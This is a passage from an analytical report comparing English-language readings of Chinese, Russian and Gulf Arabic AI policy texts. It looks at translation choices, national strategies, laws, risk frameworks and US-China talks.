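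Critics can object that a government planning to dominate others would not announce it. Kang and colleagues admit that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty, but they argue that the statements show what the state wants its citizens to believe, because China teaches them to its own people, including children in primary school. *What Does China Want?*, a supportive essay in the newsletter Pekingnology, argues that a message the party has drilled into 1.4 billion people constrains the party, because contradicting it would damage the party politically. The essay adds that many analysts accept Beijing's threats as sincere and dismiss its reassurances as propaganda, without explaining why they treat the two differently.

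Both arguments have merit, and the second is a fair criticism of much writing about China. But a reader commenting beneath the essay noted that rising powers of the past usually talked about protecting trade or recovering lost territory, and rarely about domination. Official Chinese statements would probably look much the same whether or not Beijing wanted hegemony, so counting them cannot show whether it does.

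The journal printed four letters in its summer 2026 issue. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, makes a similar objection, that the data show what China says it wants, and that what a government wants its people to believe can differ from what it believes itself. According to a summary of *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that counting how often "the United States" appears misses much of the hostility, because Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms. For example, Chinese officials often write "certain countries", and any Chinese reader knows which country they mean.

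Their criticism is probably the most useful for anyone studying AI documents. For example, a search for "the United States" would miss TC260's complaint about countries that cut off chip supplies. Guo and Zhang's word counts around anquan could have the same weakness. Software can now process far more Chinese text than any researcher can read, but the results still depend on what people choose to search for.

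In the published letters, critics also accuse Kang and colleagues of overlooking China's conduct. Its clashes with neighbours have become more frequent and riskier as its power has grown, even if its stated goals have not changed. Doshi wrote one of the letters, and Kang and colleagues replied in the same issue. An interviewer introducing them on the Sinica Podcast described China as "primarily" but not exclusively a status quo power, and that version of their claim is consistent with many clashes.

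Kang and colleagues know the language and chose authoritative sources, mainly the party's newspaper, its theoretical journal and Xi's speeches. Nobody in the exchange accuses them of mistranslating a phrase. If they are wrong, it is because they gave accurate translations too much weight, which makes China seem milder than it is.

### What a collection of cases can show

| Disputed reading | How it makes China look | Likely failure |
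|---|---|---|
| "The world's primary" AI centre | More ambitious | Mistranslation, arguably |
| Xi's unqualified support for open models | Careless about risk | Selection, within one speech |
| An imminent ban on open releases | More cautious | Access, since there was no rule to read |
| No Chinese concern with extreme risk | Careless about risk | Weighing |
| "Offensive moves" | More aggressive | Mistranslation, mild |
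| "Sharp" as violent | More aggressive | Weighing |
| "Executive power" for zhuanzheng | Milder | Mistranslation, by the critics |
| Yang's remark as doctrine | More aggressive | Weighing |
| Xi and Putin "driving these changes" | More aggressive | Mistranslation of a partial recording |
| "The dominant position" | More aggressive | Mistranslation |
| China as a status quo power | Milder | Weighing, if it is wrong |

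Most of the disputed readings make China look more aggressive or ambitious, but they are not a representative sample of English-language analysis. Mazarr and colleagues set out to examine writers with a dark view of China, so they found dark misreadings. A team that checked the most optimistic writers would have produced a different list. People also write about misreadings that support an argument or embarrass somebody important, and they have no reason to publish an article about a correct translation.

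The cases show that errors occur in both directions, and that people who know Chinese make them too. Doshi, Pottinger and their critics at RAND all read the language, and each gave at least one phrase a questionable translation. Errors by fluent readers may even be more persuasive, because most of their audience cannot check the translation.

An error rate can't be calculated from these cases, because nobody has counted the translations that caused no trouble. Mazarr and colleagues dispute Doshi's handling of at least four phrases in a long book that relies heavily on Chinese sources. They don't report how many others they checked and accepted, so four could be a small number or a large one. Mokry does report error rates, but for official translators rather than analysts.

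The rate of consequential mistranslation in English-language reports on AI would not be hard to estimate. Researchers could draw a random sample of Chinese quotations from these reports, ask several translators who had not seen the published English to translate them, and count how often the differences would change a report's conclusion. The sample would need to include reports by both optimists and pessimists. The results might show that translation errors are rare but errors of emphasis are common, as the AI cases suggest.

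## Russian-language sources

English-speaking analysts have argued over many Chinese phrases about AI, but their writing on Russia often starts from one sentence that President Vladimir Putin spoke to schoolchildren in 2017. The Russian record goes well beyond that sentence, and they have studied it much less.

### What Putin told the schoolchildren

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin held an "open lesson" in Yaroslavl about choosing a career, which the Kremlin expected more than a million pupils to watch online. Russian media quoted him as saying, "Тот, кто станет лидером в этой сфере, будет властелином мира." The usual English version, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world", is accurate, though *vlastelin* (властелин) is a grand, slightly old-fashioned word for a ruler that Russians know from the title of *The Lord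 of the Rings*. *The Outsider* (Nocetti, 2020), a report for the French institute Ifri, calls the remark hyperbole, and the choice of word supports that.

The American news site GantNews published one of the fuller English accounts. Just before the famous sentence, Putin spoke of huge opportunities and of threats that are hard to foresee. Just after it, he said that it would be better if no particular "pair of hands" gained a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader, it would share its technology with the world, "like we are doing now with atomic and nuclear technology". AP's report from the same day, *Putin* (2017), also includes the monopoly point and the promise to share. English readers could therefore have known the whole passage from the start.

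The official English record is less helpful. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), as reposted on the website Russialist, contains only the opening remarks. In them, Putin told pupils that some countries had more people and better technology, and that Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty. He added that he meant competitors, not enemies. He did not mention AI, so an analyst looking in this text for his famous sentence about AI would not find it.

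Later writers mostly kept the sentence and dropped what followed. Four days after the lesson, CNAS's *Putin and Musk are right* (2017), a Washington think tank commentary, paired it with Elon Musk's view that competition between countries over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. A much-read academic article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), opens with the remark and includes his mention of threats, but ends the quotation at "ruler of the world". Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* reported Putin as saying that the leading country would also lead in military might, which neither of the fuller accounts contains. A London School of Economics blog post gave the remark a benign reading, that new business and social leaders would emerge. That is hard to reconcile with Putin's comparison to nuclear technology, which is a matter for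 states.

On its own, the sentence sounds like a bid for supremacy, but in the full passage Putin seems more worried that somebody else will get there first. The promise to share is less generous than it sounds, because Russia mostly shares nuclear technology by selling reactors, with fuel and services that tie the buyer to Russia for decades. His later statements fit this reading. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* reports that he warned an AI conference that the West must not gain a monopoly, and one aim of Russia's 2026 AI law is to promote Russian models abroad.

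The passage shows little about AI safety intentions, since Putin named no specific threat. Three weeks later, on a visit to the technology company Yandex, he asked its head, Arkady Volozh, when AI would "eat us". According to Big Think, Volozh paused and said he hoped never. The question was probably a joke, but it suggests that Putin had at least heard of the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

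### What he has told Russians since

Putin's later remarks are more specific about what worries him. At a conference in 2020 he said that AI carried dangers and that, as with nuclear energy, its effects depended on how carefully people used it. A Russian publication printed part of the transcript under the headline "People must control machines" (Человек должен контролировать машины). The headline resembles the Chinese formula about human control, but in the passage Putin attributes the danger to careless people rather than to the machines.

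In November 2024, Russia's education ministry rewrote a patriotic school lesson at short notice around Putin's latest comments on AI. *Russian authorities rush out new 'patriotic' lesson for high schoolers* (2024), from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, reports that this was the first time the government had changed the course in mid-semester because of a presidential speech. Pupils in grades 8 to 11 were to study his remark that "AI is impossible to ban", along with others on "sovereign AI". The lesson was written for a domestic audience, and it shows that the state wanted teenagers to associate AI with independence from foreigners.

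The most distinctive worry came in August 2026, when Putin met young teachers and students in Novosibirsk. According to NeMoskva's *Gray matter is shrinking* (2026), he said AI might divide people into an intellectual elite and those who press buttons without thinking, whose grey matter shrinks "like shagreen leather". The phrase puzzles an English reader, but in Russian it recalls Balzac's novel about a magic skin that shrinks each time it grants its owner a wish, the same bargain Putin was describing. Most English-language lists of extreme risks leave out the fear that AI will make people stupid, so analysts who look for the listed risks are likely to overlook it.

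### The strategy of 2019 and its revision

Russia's main AI policy statement is the national strategy that Putin approved in October 2019. CSET published a complete English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), within 18 days.

Two paragraphs of the strategy cover topics that interest safety researchers. Paragraph 8 acknowledges that neural networks are extremely difficult to interpret, but treats this mainly as a commercial problem, because people who don't understand how a system reached its results may refuse to use it. Paragraph 9 concerns "strong" AI, which could solve many kinds of problem as a person does. It predicts benefits, but also "negative consequences caused by the social and technological changes" that accompany the technology. That phrase could refer to unemployment as easily as to loss of control.

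Paragraph 19 lists seven principles that everyone carrying out the strategy must observe. CSET calls the second one "security". It forbids using AI to deliberately harm people or organizations, and it requires officials to prevent and minimize the risks of negative consequences. English speakers would normally call the second part safety, so an analyst who saw only the heading might think the principle was about cybersecurity.

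CSET's own summaries do not mention the strategy's safety provisions. The note introducing the translation describes goals for making Russia a leading AI power, and CSET's later overview of its Russian translations describes the strategy in terms of leading positions and economic development. Both fairly reflect the strategy's main content.

Putin substantially amended the strategy by decree on 15 February 2024. It is unclear whether anyone has published a full English translation of the amended version. The most detailed English account is *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (2025) by Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, three employees of Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russian AI development. It reports ten new definitions, including one for large generative models, and new sections on trustworthy AI and safe use. The number of areas marked for regulation rose from 9 to 28,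 so readers who rely on CSET's 2019 translation miss most of the current regulatory agenda.

Their account has its own slant. Much of the agenda they describe would benefit Sberbank by removing barriers for developers, such as limits on access to data and uncertainty over who is liable for a model's output.

The amendments also make it harder to tell what the second principle covers. *AI regulation in Russia* (2024), which the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky wrote four months after the decree, lists both "safety" and "security" among the strategy's principles, while the 2019 translation has only "security". Either the decree added a principle or Kaspersky used two English words for *bezopasnost*, and a reader who doesn't know Russian can't tell which.

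### The ethics code and "trusted" AI

Companies rather than ministries wrote Russia's AI ethics code. The AI Alliance, an association that includes Sberbank and Yandex, launched it in 2021 with government support, and developers sign it voluntarily. Kaspersky describes a commission that assesses the risks of AI systems, checks whether the code works and collects examples of good practice.

The alliance has also published the code in English. Its clause on controlling recursive self-improvement encourages developers to cooperate in identifying the threats that "strong" AI could bring, and adds that the state should control the use of such technology. The clause shows that people in the Russian industry had considered recursive self-improvement by 2021, five years before TC260 put it in the preface to its third framework. But it is only a few lines in a voluntary document, so it proves little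 about what companies do. Neither Kaspersky nor Neznamov and colleagues mention the clause in their English accounts of the code.

Official work on reliability mostly uses the term доверенный (doverennyi) AI. The word means "trusted", in the sense that somebody has decided to trust a thing, and security engineers use it for equipment that has passed the required checks. Neznamov and colleagues write "trustworthy" instead, the word that European ethics guidelines use for a quality of the system itself. Their choice makes the Russian programme sound more like the European one than it is.

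The programme's membership suggests a focus on security. In December 2023, Arutyun Avetisyan, director of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute for System Programming, gave a presentation called "Trusted artificial intelligence". In May 2024 his institute joined a new consortium on the security of AI technology, supported by the digital ministry. The other two members that Kaspersky names are the Academy of Cryptography and a national centre for digital cryptography, whose cryptographers would naturally start with attacks on models and data theft.

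By Kaspersky's count, Russia had more than 100 technical standards for AI in force by mid-2024, including some on functional safety, the robustness of neural networks, bias and risk management. The functional safety standard adapts an international document that is already available in English. Certification against the standards is voluntary.

A mandatory check for "trusted" models came close to becoming law. In June 2026, Alexander Zatsarinny, an information security specialist at the Academy of Sciences, described a draft AI law from that March in a lecture to the Interior Ministry's academy. The draft provided for a register of trusted models that had passed quality tests and security checks by the FSB, the domestic security service, and FSTEC, which oversees technical protection of information. It exempted defence and security uses. Zatsarinny said the drafters had already softened some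 points after businesses warned that their costs could rise by 20 to 40 percent.

### The law of 2026

The law that Putin signed on 26 July 2026 was much narrower than the original draft, and its title had changed from the regulation of AI to support for its development. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a note from a Russian law firm, explains that the draft covered the whole AI market, while the final version regulates large foundation models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that these models must have at least one billion parameters. Models small enough to run on a phone can meet that threshold, so it does not single out the systems that cause the most concern about loss of control.

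*Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) describes a framework law of only 13 articles that creates two privileged classes of model. A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life, while a "national" model may include foreign open-source components. Developers of both must show the state that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government can then require its own information systems and other sensitive sectors to use only these models. The rules on the two classes take effect in March 2027.

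The values test resembles China's requirement that chatbots respect core socialist values, and it raises the same doubt about what officials mean by a safe model. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* notes that the law contains no list of forbidden prompts, so developers have to guess what will satisfy the assessors and will probably block more than they need to. In April 2026 a deputy digital minister, Alexander Shoitov, said that AI should have censorship mechanisms for both questions and answers. The Atlantic Council's account mentions no register of trusted models, so the security check may have been dropped while the values test remained.

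The law's principles are broader than the Atlantic Council's account suggests. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) lists technological independence, human rights and freedoms, respect for human free will, security, and traditional values. The Atlantic Council discusses independence and values but omits free will and security. The omission makes little practical difference so far, since traditional values have an assessment attached and the other principles may not. But it leaves readers unaware of the free will principle, the only one that matches Putin's worry about people who only press buttons.

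English-language reports also disagree about whether Russia's AI law requires labels on AI-generated audio and video. *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that it does. Meduza reports that large platforms must let users add labels, but that nobody has to use them. Meduza is almost certainly right, because www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) described in June how the drafters had removed mandatory labelling. The drafters also left liability for a model's output to later regulations. Xinhua's version makes the law look stricter about deception than it is.

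| Text | In English | What English summaries tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 strategy | Full translation by CSET | The safety half of the "security" principle; the passage on strong AI |
| 2024 amendments | Detailed summary by Neznamov and colleagues; full translation unclear | Whether safety and security are now separate principles |
| Ethics code | The AI Alliance's own version | The clause on recursive self-improvement |
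| "Trusted" AI programme | Summary by Kaspersky; some standards have international originals | The difference between "trusted" and "trustworthy" |
| 2026 law | Press and law-firm summaries; full translation unclear | The principles of security and free will; voluntary labelling |

### Russian experts on loss of control

The clearest Russian statement about AI escaping human control comes from the Diplomatic Academy, which trains staff for the foreign ministry. The introduction to its July 2024 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Geopolitics*, attributes the near-term dangers to people, through military AI, cyberattacks and disinformation. It then warns that nobody can rule out AI developing субъектность (subyektnost, roughly "agency") even in the medium term, and that experts need to study the risks in advance because the fate of all humanity is at stake.

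Subyektnost is awkward to translate because it can mean either agency (the capacity to act for oneself) or the status of a person with rights. Translating it as "subjectivity" would make the report seem to be about conscious machines, much as a literal translation does with Zhang Bo's warnings. Russian lawyers discuss the legal sense separately. For instance, a July 2026 article in the Moscow journal Legal Issues in the Digital Age argues that courts will not recognize algorithms as subjects of law.

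The Diplomatic Academy's report represents the ministry only loosely, and much of it concerns American dominance. It warns that Russia could become a "virtual colony" of American technology companies, and suggests that Russia lead a coalition of states that want to keep their data within their borders. It also proposes international rules to prevent an AI arms race that would be hard to control. An official could support that proposal without sharing the fear about humanity's fate.

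Scientists have followed the foreign debate too. In 2023 Alexei Semenov, a member of the Academy of Sciences, published an article in one of its journals on what he called the singularity in AI, reviewing the main public documents that voiced concern about the technology. Neznamov and colleagues cite dozens of Russian laws and programmes but do not discuss loss of control. They describe practical safety measures. Since 2024, for example, companies that test AI under special legal regimes, such as operators of driverless cars, must insure themselves against harming people, and a commission investigates any harm that occurs. A foreign regulator might learn more from those investigations than from a declaration about human control.

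These texts are too few to show how much Russian research exists on alignment or loss of control. A small amount would be normal for a country with Russia's research output. Zatsarinny's slides, using OECD data, list about 2,700 AI publications a year for Russia and about 67,600 for China. If Russian researchers devoted the same share of their work to frontier safety as Chinese researchers, Concordia AI's count of 57 Chinese papers in April 2026 would imply two or three Russian papers a month. Nobody appears to run a similar count for Russia, and a search in Russian alone would miss the many Russian machine-learning papers written in English. Claiming that Russia has no debate about extreme risks would repeat the mistake Thomas Mahnken made about China.

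### Military AI and the people who cover it

English-language specialists on Russian AI have mostly concentrated on weapons. CNA, an American research organization that works largely for the US military, based its biweekly bulletin *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) on Russian-language sources. The bulletin also covered civilian AI, but its stated interest was in how Russia was applying AI to its armed forces. Nocetti also gives military AI a central place, arguing that the state had handed large parts of AI development to the army and the defence industry.

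Nocetti found 21 sessions on AI at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum in June 2019. They covered subjects such as health, employment and the transparency of algorithms, and only a tiny minority dealt with geopolitics. He concluded that Russian views of AI were quite similar to Western ones, a finding that has received far less attention than Putin's sentence.

Still, the Russian sources justify much of the attention to weapons, especially since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Zatsarinny said in a lecture that the state armaments programme now had a section on AI, and that his research centre had led the work on AI for the Military-Industrial Commission since 2024. He set out six directions for AI in defence and policing, including trusted software and hardware, training data and test facilities, but did not include keeping a human in charge of weapons. The lecture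 is more worrying about Russian military AI than the civilian strategy is, and the worry is justified, since even the stricter draft law exempted defence.

Samuel Bendett, a CNA analyst who reads Russian and is probably the best-known English-language specialist on the subject, has kept publishing since 2022, with much of his work on drones and the war. It is unclear whether anyone still follows Russian civilian AI as regularly as the old bulletin did. After the Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the AI law on 8 July 2026, law firms published three of the English explanations that appeared within about two weeks. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came first, five days after the vote.

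Lawyers write for clients who need to know their obligations, so they have little reason to ask whether the principle of bezopasnost covers a model that resists being switched off. The subordinate regulations may answer that question. Thotahewage and Tarasenko, of the Moscow firm Lidings, expected the first regulations in autumn 2026, and law firms will probably again write the first English summaries.

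## Arabic-language sources from the Gulf states

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar issue most of their main AI policies in both Arabic and English, and their laboratories publish mostly in English. The language barrier is therefore a weaker excuse for knowing little about these states' AI safety intentions than about Russia's.

### Which version counts

Arabic is the official language of all three countries, and their courts go by the Arabic text of a law. This rarely matters for AI, because nearly all of their AI documents are strategies or guidance. Saudi Arabia's ethics principles, the UAE's national strategy and Qatar's 2019 strategy create few enforceable duties. One of the few binding rules is in English. Dubai's International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own commercial law, added provisions on autonomous systems to its data protection rules in 2023.

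Some of the policies also seem to have been drafted first in English. Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, who work mainly in English, drafted much of Qatar's AI strategy. The strategy does not include extreme risks among its six themes, which are education, access to data, jobs, business, research and ethics.

The UAE Government issued the *UAE Position on AI Policy* in September 2024. The initials of its six principles spell ACCESS in English. The acronym doesn't work in Arabic, so the Arabic version prints the English words in brackets. It translates "checkpoints within AI tools" as نقاط تفتيش (nuqat taftish), the usual term for roadblocks where police search cars. An official writing in Arabic would be unlikely to use that phrase for software, which suggests that the text was translated from English.

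### One clause in Arabic and English

The last of the six principles is Safety, or السلامة (salama). Its first clause reads تلتزم دولة الإمارات بتعزيز سلامة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي, literally "the UAE commits to strengthening the safety of the use of artificial intelligence". In the official English, the UAE is "committed to enhancing artificial intelligence security", which translates salama as "security" and omits "use". The Arabic clause is about people using AI safely, but the English could be read as a commitment to protect AI systems from hackers.

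In the next lines, the government cites two pieces of evidence for its commitment. The first is its membership of a group of countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree on conduct for developers of advanced AI. The second is the UAE Cybersecurity Council, which protects the country's networks, and here the Arabic word is amn (security). So although "security" is the less faithful English translation, it may describe the policy rather well.

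The Arabic text uses a third word, أمان (aman), where it describes the UAE as helping to shape standards that ensure the aman of AI. The English version translates this as "AI security". But aman can mean either safety or security, and elsewhere the English version translates it as "safe". Arabic, at least as Emirati officials write it, therefore separates safety from security less neatly than the pair salama and amn suggests.

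In English, the UAE supports "the development of international rules" to hold countries accountable for AI tools meant to harm or destabilize others. In Arabic, it supports imposing (فرض, fard) such rules. Under Mokry's scheme for Chinese foreign policy texts, this would be a difference in degree, with the Arabic being stronger.

Little can be concluded from the stronger verb in the Arabic version. The English sentence uses "development" twice, and a translator may have wanted to avoid the repetition. But the document also promises solutions for the UAE's "diverse and intersectional community" in English and for "Emirati society" in Arabic. Somebody clearly adjusted the wording for different readers, so the stronger verb could be deliberate. Neither version gives a reason for the differences.

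The UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out 12 principles in a few pages. Systems must meet "the highest safety standards", which the charter does not name, and the UAE encourages people to modify or remove systems that pose risks. Human oversight is meant to correct errors and biases. The principle on "peaceful coexistence with AI" is only that technology should not compromise human security or rights, though its name could suggest a concern with machines turning on people.

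The charter is non-binding, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out. The older national strategy, launched in 2017, aims to make the country a global leader in AI by 2031 and to spread the technology through health care, transport, energy and government. A close reader of Arabic might find more small differences in these documents, but not a hidden policy on loss of control, because the texts contain so little detail.

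### Saudi Arabia's borrowed rules

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) regulates AI under a cabinet resolution of December 2019. In September 2023 it issued its AI ethics principles, whose Arabic text sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, with spam filters at the lowest. SDAIA does not permit systems at the highest level, such as social scoring, which pose an "unacceptable risk" to people's safety, livelihoods and rights.

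The levels, the spam filters and the phrase about safety, livelihoods and rights all closely match the European Commission's descriptions of its own AI law. The Saudi ban is weaker, however. SDAIA measures compliance through voluntary registration and offers badges as an incentive. Its paragraph on forbidden systems also ends with the same sentence it uses for high-risk systems, telling operators to observe the relevant legal requirements, which, read literally, contradicts the ban.

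The passage on human control appears to come from UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Supports Saudi Arabia's Leadership in Shaping Global AI Ethics* cites as a model for Saudi policy. UNESCO calls for "final human determination" where a decision is irreversible or a matter of life and death. SDAIA covers the same two cases and follows UNESCO in rejecting social scoring and mass surveillance, but it requires only human oversight (إشراف بشري), which does not necessarily give a person the final decision. This change in wording is a better clue to Saudi intentions than the principle itself, since SDAIA presumably knew UNESCO's stronger wording.

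English sources often misjudge the status of Saudi documents:

| Document | In English-language sources | In Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics principles, September 2023 | Final, version 1.0 (Lexology); version 2.0 (DataGuidance); draft (JD Supra) | "First version" |
| National AI risk framework, 2026 | Published in April (Gowling WLG); draft open for comment (International Trade Administration); adopted on 14 July (Digital Policy Alert) | "Launched" (Okaz) |

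Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law* agrees with the Arabic text of the ethics principles. DataGuidance's *Saudi Arabia* probably counts the earlier consultation draft as the first version. JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* calls the text a draft, but correctly adds that no Saudi AI regulation had the force of law when it appeared.

The Saudi National Cybersecurity Authority's *Draft of AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* and its Arabic version both use the word "guidelines" in the text, but the authority named both files "AI Cybersecurity Controls". Its controls, unlike its guidelines, are normally mandatory for the organizations they cover, so a reader going by the file names would wrongly think that Saudi Arabia was about to impose binding rules.

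### How the Saudi framework scores a catastrophe

Saudi Arabia's risk framework is the most detailed Gulf text on AI risks. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* lists its seven categories: bias and harm, privacy and security, misinformation, harmful use, human-machine interaction, social and environmental effects, and safety and limitations. Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, also reports seven, but its list includes cybersecurity, transparency and accountability, and largely repeats SDAIA's ethics principles. Gowling WLG mentions "loss of human control" and Okaz does not, so in this case the English source was more informative than the Arabic one.

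Gowling WLG's list has the same seven domains, in the same order, as *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), a catalogue that researchers at MIT and elsewhere compiled from existing lists of AI risks. Both also classify each risk by whether a person or an AI causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after a system goes into use. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, though no source states that SDAIA borrowed the scheme.

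The likely origin affects how to read "loss of human control". The catalogue's domain on human-computer interaction covers people who rely too much on machines and hand over their decisions, while its last domain, on safety, covers AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. Gowling WLG lists loss of human control beside over-reliance and excessive trust, so SDAIA probably means people handing their decisions to machines. A vaguer entry about systems doing things they were not meant to do may refer to AI pursuing its own goals.

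The framework's arithmetic also leaves little room for extreme risks. An organization rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 4 and multiplies them:

Risk level = likelihood × impact

A product of 1 or 2 is low, 3 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high, and 16 catastrophic. A failure that would threaten public safety gets the top impact score of 4. If it has less than a 1 percent chance of happening in a year, it scores 1 × 4 = 4, a medium risk. Such a failure is rated catastrophic only if it has at least a 50 percent chance of happening each year.

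SDAIA's worked example is a government office that uses a language model to draft memos, with a person checking every draft. SDAIA identifies eight risks there and rates them all medium, so a rare disaster could end up in the same band as a badly drafted memo. CAICT's ranking in China has a similar flaw because both methods suit an organization that is managing familiar products.

SDAIA is aware of the foreign debate about more advanced AI systems. Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026* describes SDAIA's second year of work on that report, a scientific review that covers loss of control. According to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Study Discloses Revolution of Artificial General Intelligence*, SDAIA has also studied how to govern AI with human-level general abilities. The newspaper's summary of the study begins with automation, economic growth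 and scientific discovery. Work of this kind requires little commitment, so neither activity is strong evidence of intent.

### The AI law that is about data centres

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law mentions AI only in its title, as Nick O'Connell, a lawyer in Saudi Arabia, points out in *KSA*. The draft would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under foreign legal rules, an arrangement often called a data embassy. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* quotes a provision on protecting "the Kingdom's safety, national security, and sovereignty", where "safety" means the safety of the state.

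The communications regulator published the draft Global AI Hub law in April 2025 and took comments until 14 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation on draft Global AI Hub*. If the draft becomes law, it will take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette. English-language summaries would certainly follow, since foreign investors are the intended users.

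### What is only in Arabic

Some Arabic material has no obvious English counterpart. One example is a guide to adopting AI that the Saudi communications regulator wrote for technology companies in July 2026. The regulator states that the guide is not binding. The Arab Charter on AI Ethics of 2025 is a 59-page guidance document for Arab states. A June 2025 charter from the Arab League's education and culture organization deals with the risks of AI in schools and cultural life.

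Much of this writing also draws on foreign models. An Arabic booklet for executives, in its second edition by April 2024, uses the five AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), which include "robustness, security and safety". The American standards agency NIST has posted an Arabic translation of its AI risk framework. Arab scholars in turn cite Gulf texts. Two Algerian academics used SDAIA's guidelines as their model in a 2025 article on ethics and trust.

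SDAIA publishes separate guidelines on generative AI for government staff and for the public. The stated aims of the 2025 Arabic edition for the public are to encourage investment and responsible use. The text still refers to media interest in "recent months", which suggests that SDAIA changed little from the first edition.

Arabic matters most for following Islamic legal debate. Jurists ask whether a Muslim may rely on a machine for a religious ruling, and who must pay when a machine causes harm. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists based in Jeddah, discussed AI at its 2025 session in Doha. This debate has some influence on policy, because SDAIA bases its risk framework on Islamic values that include justice, human dignity and doing no harm. A well-known legal maxim forbids both inflicting harm and returning it, and a jurist could apply it to a dangerous AI system without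 new doctrine.

It is unclear whether jurists have done so. Nobody appears to have searched Arabic religious or academic writing for discussion of loss of control, or to have collected ministers' Arabic speeches on AI. The UAE's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, often speaks in English at international events, but foreigners can't easily check whether he tells Emiratis the same things. There is too little evidence to claim that the Gulf has no such debate.

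### What the laboratories disclose

The Gulf's model builders write for an international market. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research body in Abu Dhabi, makes the open-weight Falcon models. In its 2023 notes on Falcon 40B, TII warned that the model would repeat stereotypes and biases common on the internet, and advised against commercial use without a risk assessment. The notes contained no tests for dangerous capabilities.

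TII and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, both signed the Seoul commitments on frontier AI safety in 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks. G42 published its framework in English in early 2025, with thresholds for help with biological weapons and for cyberattacks. The frameworks METR had collected by the end of that year did not include one from TII. TII is very unlikely to have fulfilled an international promise only in Arabic.

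Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, has done the most distinctive research. In 2024 its researchers published a set of nearly 5,800 questions that test the safeguards of language models in Arabic. They judged answers on controversial subjects twice, once from a government's point of view and once from the opposition's. They thus openly treated what counts as a "safe" answer as a political question, which Chinese standards settle in the state's favour. The paper is in English, although its subject is Arabic.

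HUMAIN, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025, runs a chatbot built on ALLaM, an Arabic model that the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) began developing. HUMAIN has promoted the chatbot's fit with Islamic values and Saudi culture, but it does not appear to have published a framework for extreme risks.

### What English-language analysts look for

Official American interest in the Saudi risk framework has been commercial. *Saudi Arabia ICT*, from the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, presents the consultation as a chance for American industry "to shape Saudi Arabia's AI governance". *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025), a note from the consultancy DGA Group, describes the country's ambition to become a hub for digital infrastructure. Since 2024, think tanks have mostly debated which advanced chips Washington should let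 the Gulf buy and whether the technology might leak to China.

Those are reasonable priorities, because the Gulf's money and electricity matter more to the course of AI than its models do, and a state that hosts very large data centres for American companies could affect safety by controlling them. But an analyst who asks only whether Abu Dhabi leans towards Washington or Beijing will not ask why TII has no published framework, or how SDAIA scores the risk of a rare disaster. Analysts could answer these last two questions largely from English sources.

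None of the main translation projects covers Arabic AI policy regularly. As with Russia, law firms translate some of the material, but they are unlikely to translate rulings by jurists, ministers' speeches to domestic audiences or Arabic journal articles.

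## What the gap does to cooperation proposals

Anyone proposing that the United States and China cooperate on AI safety has to judge what the two have already agreed and what each fears. Their official talks are the natural place to start, because both governments usually publish readouts, so a reader can compare the Chinese and American texts.

### Two accounts of the same meetings

China and the United States held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an English-language account by a Chinese university, follows China's foreign ministry in describing the talks as in-depth, professional and constructive. It omits a later line of the ministry's readout, which gave China's 严正立场 (yanzheng lichang, "solemn position") on American restrictions and "suppression" (打压,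 daya) in AI. The American readout also omits that complaint, but mentions that the United States raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Each government reported its own complaint, and both complaints are easy to translate, so the difference between the readouts is political.

In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, gives the Chinese wording as 维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. It matches the White House's English almost word for word, so officials evidently agreed on the wording in both languages. As of June 2026, it was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026).

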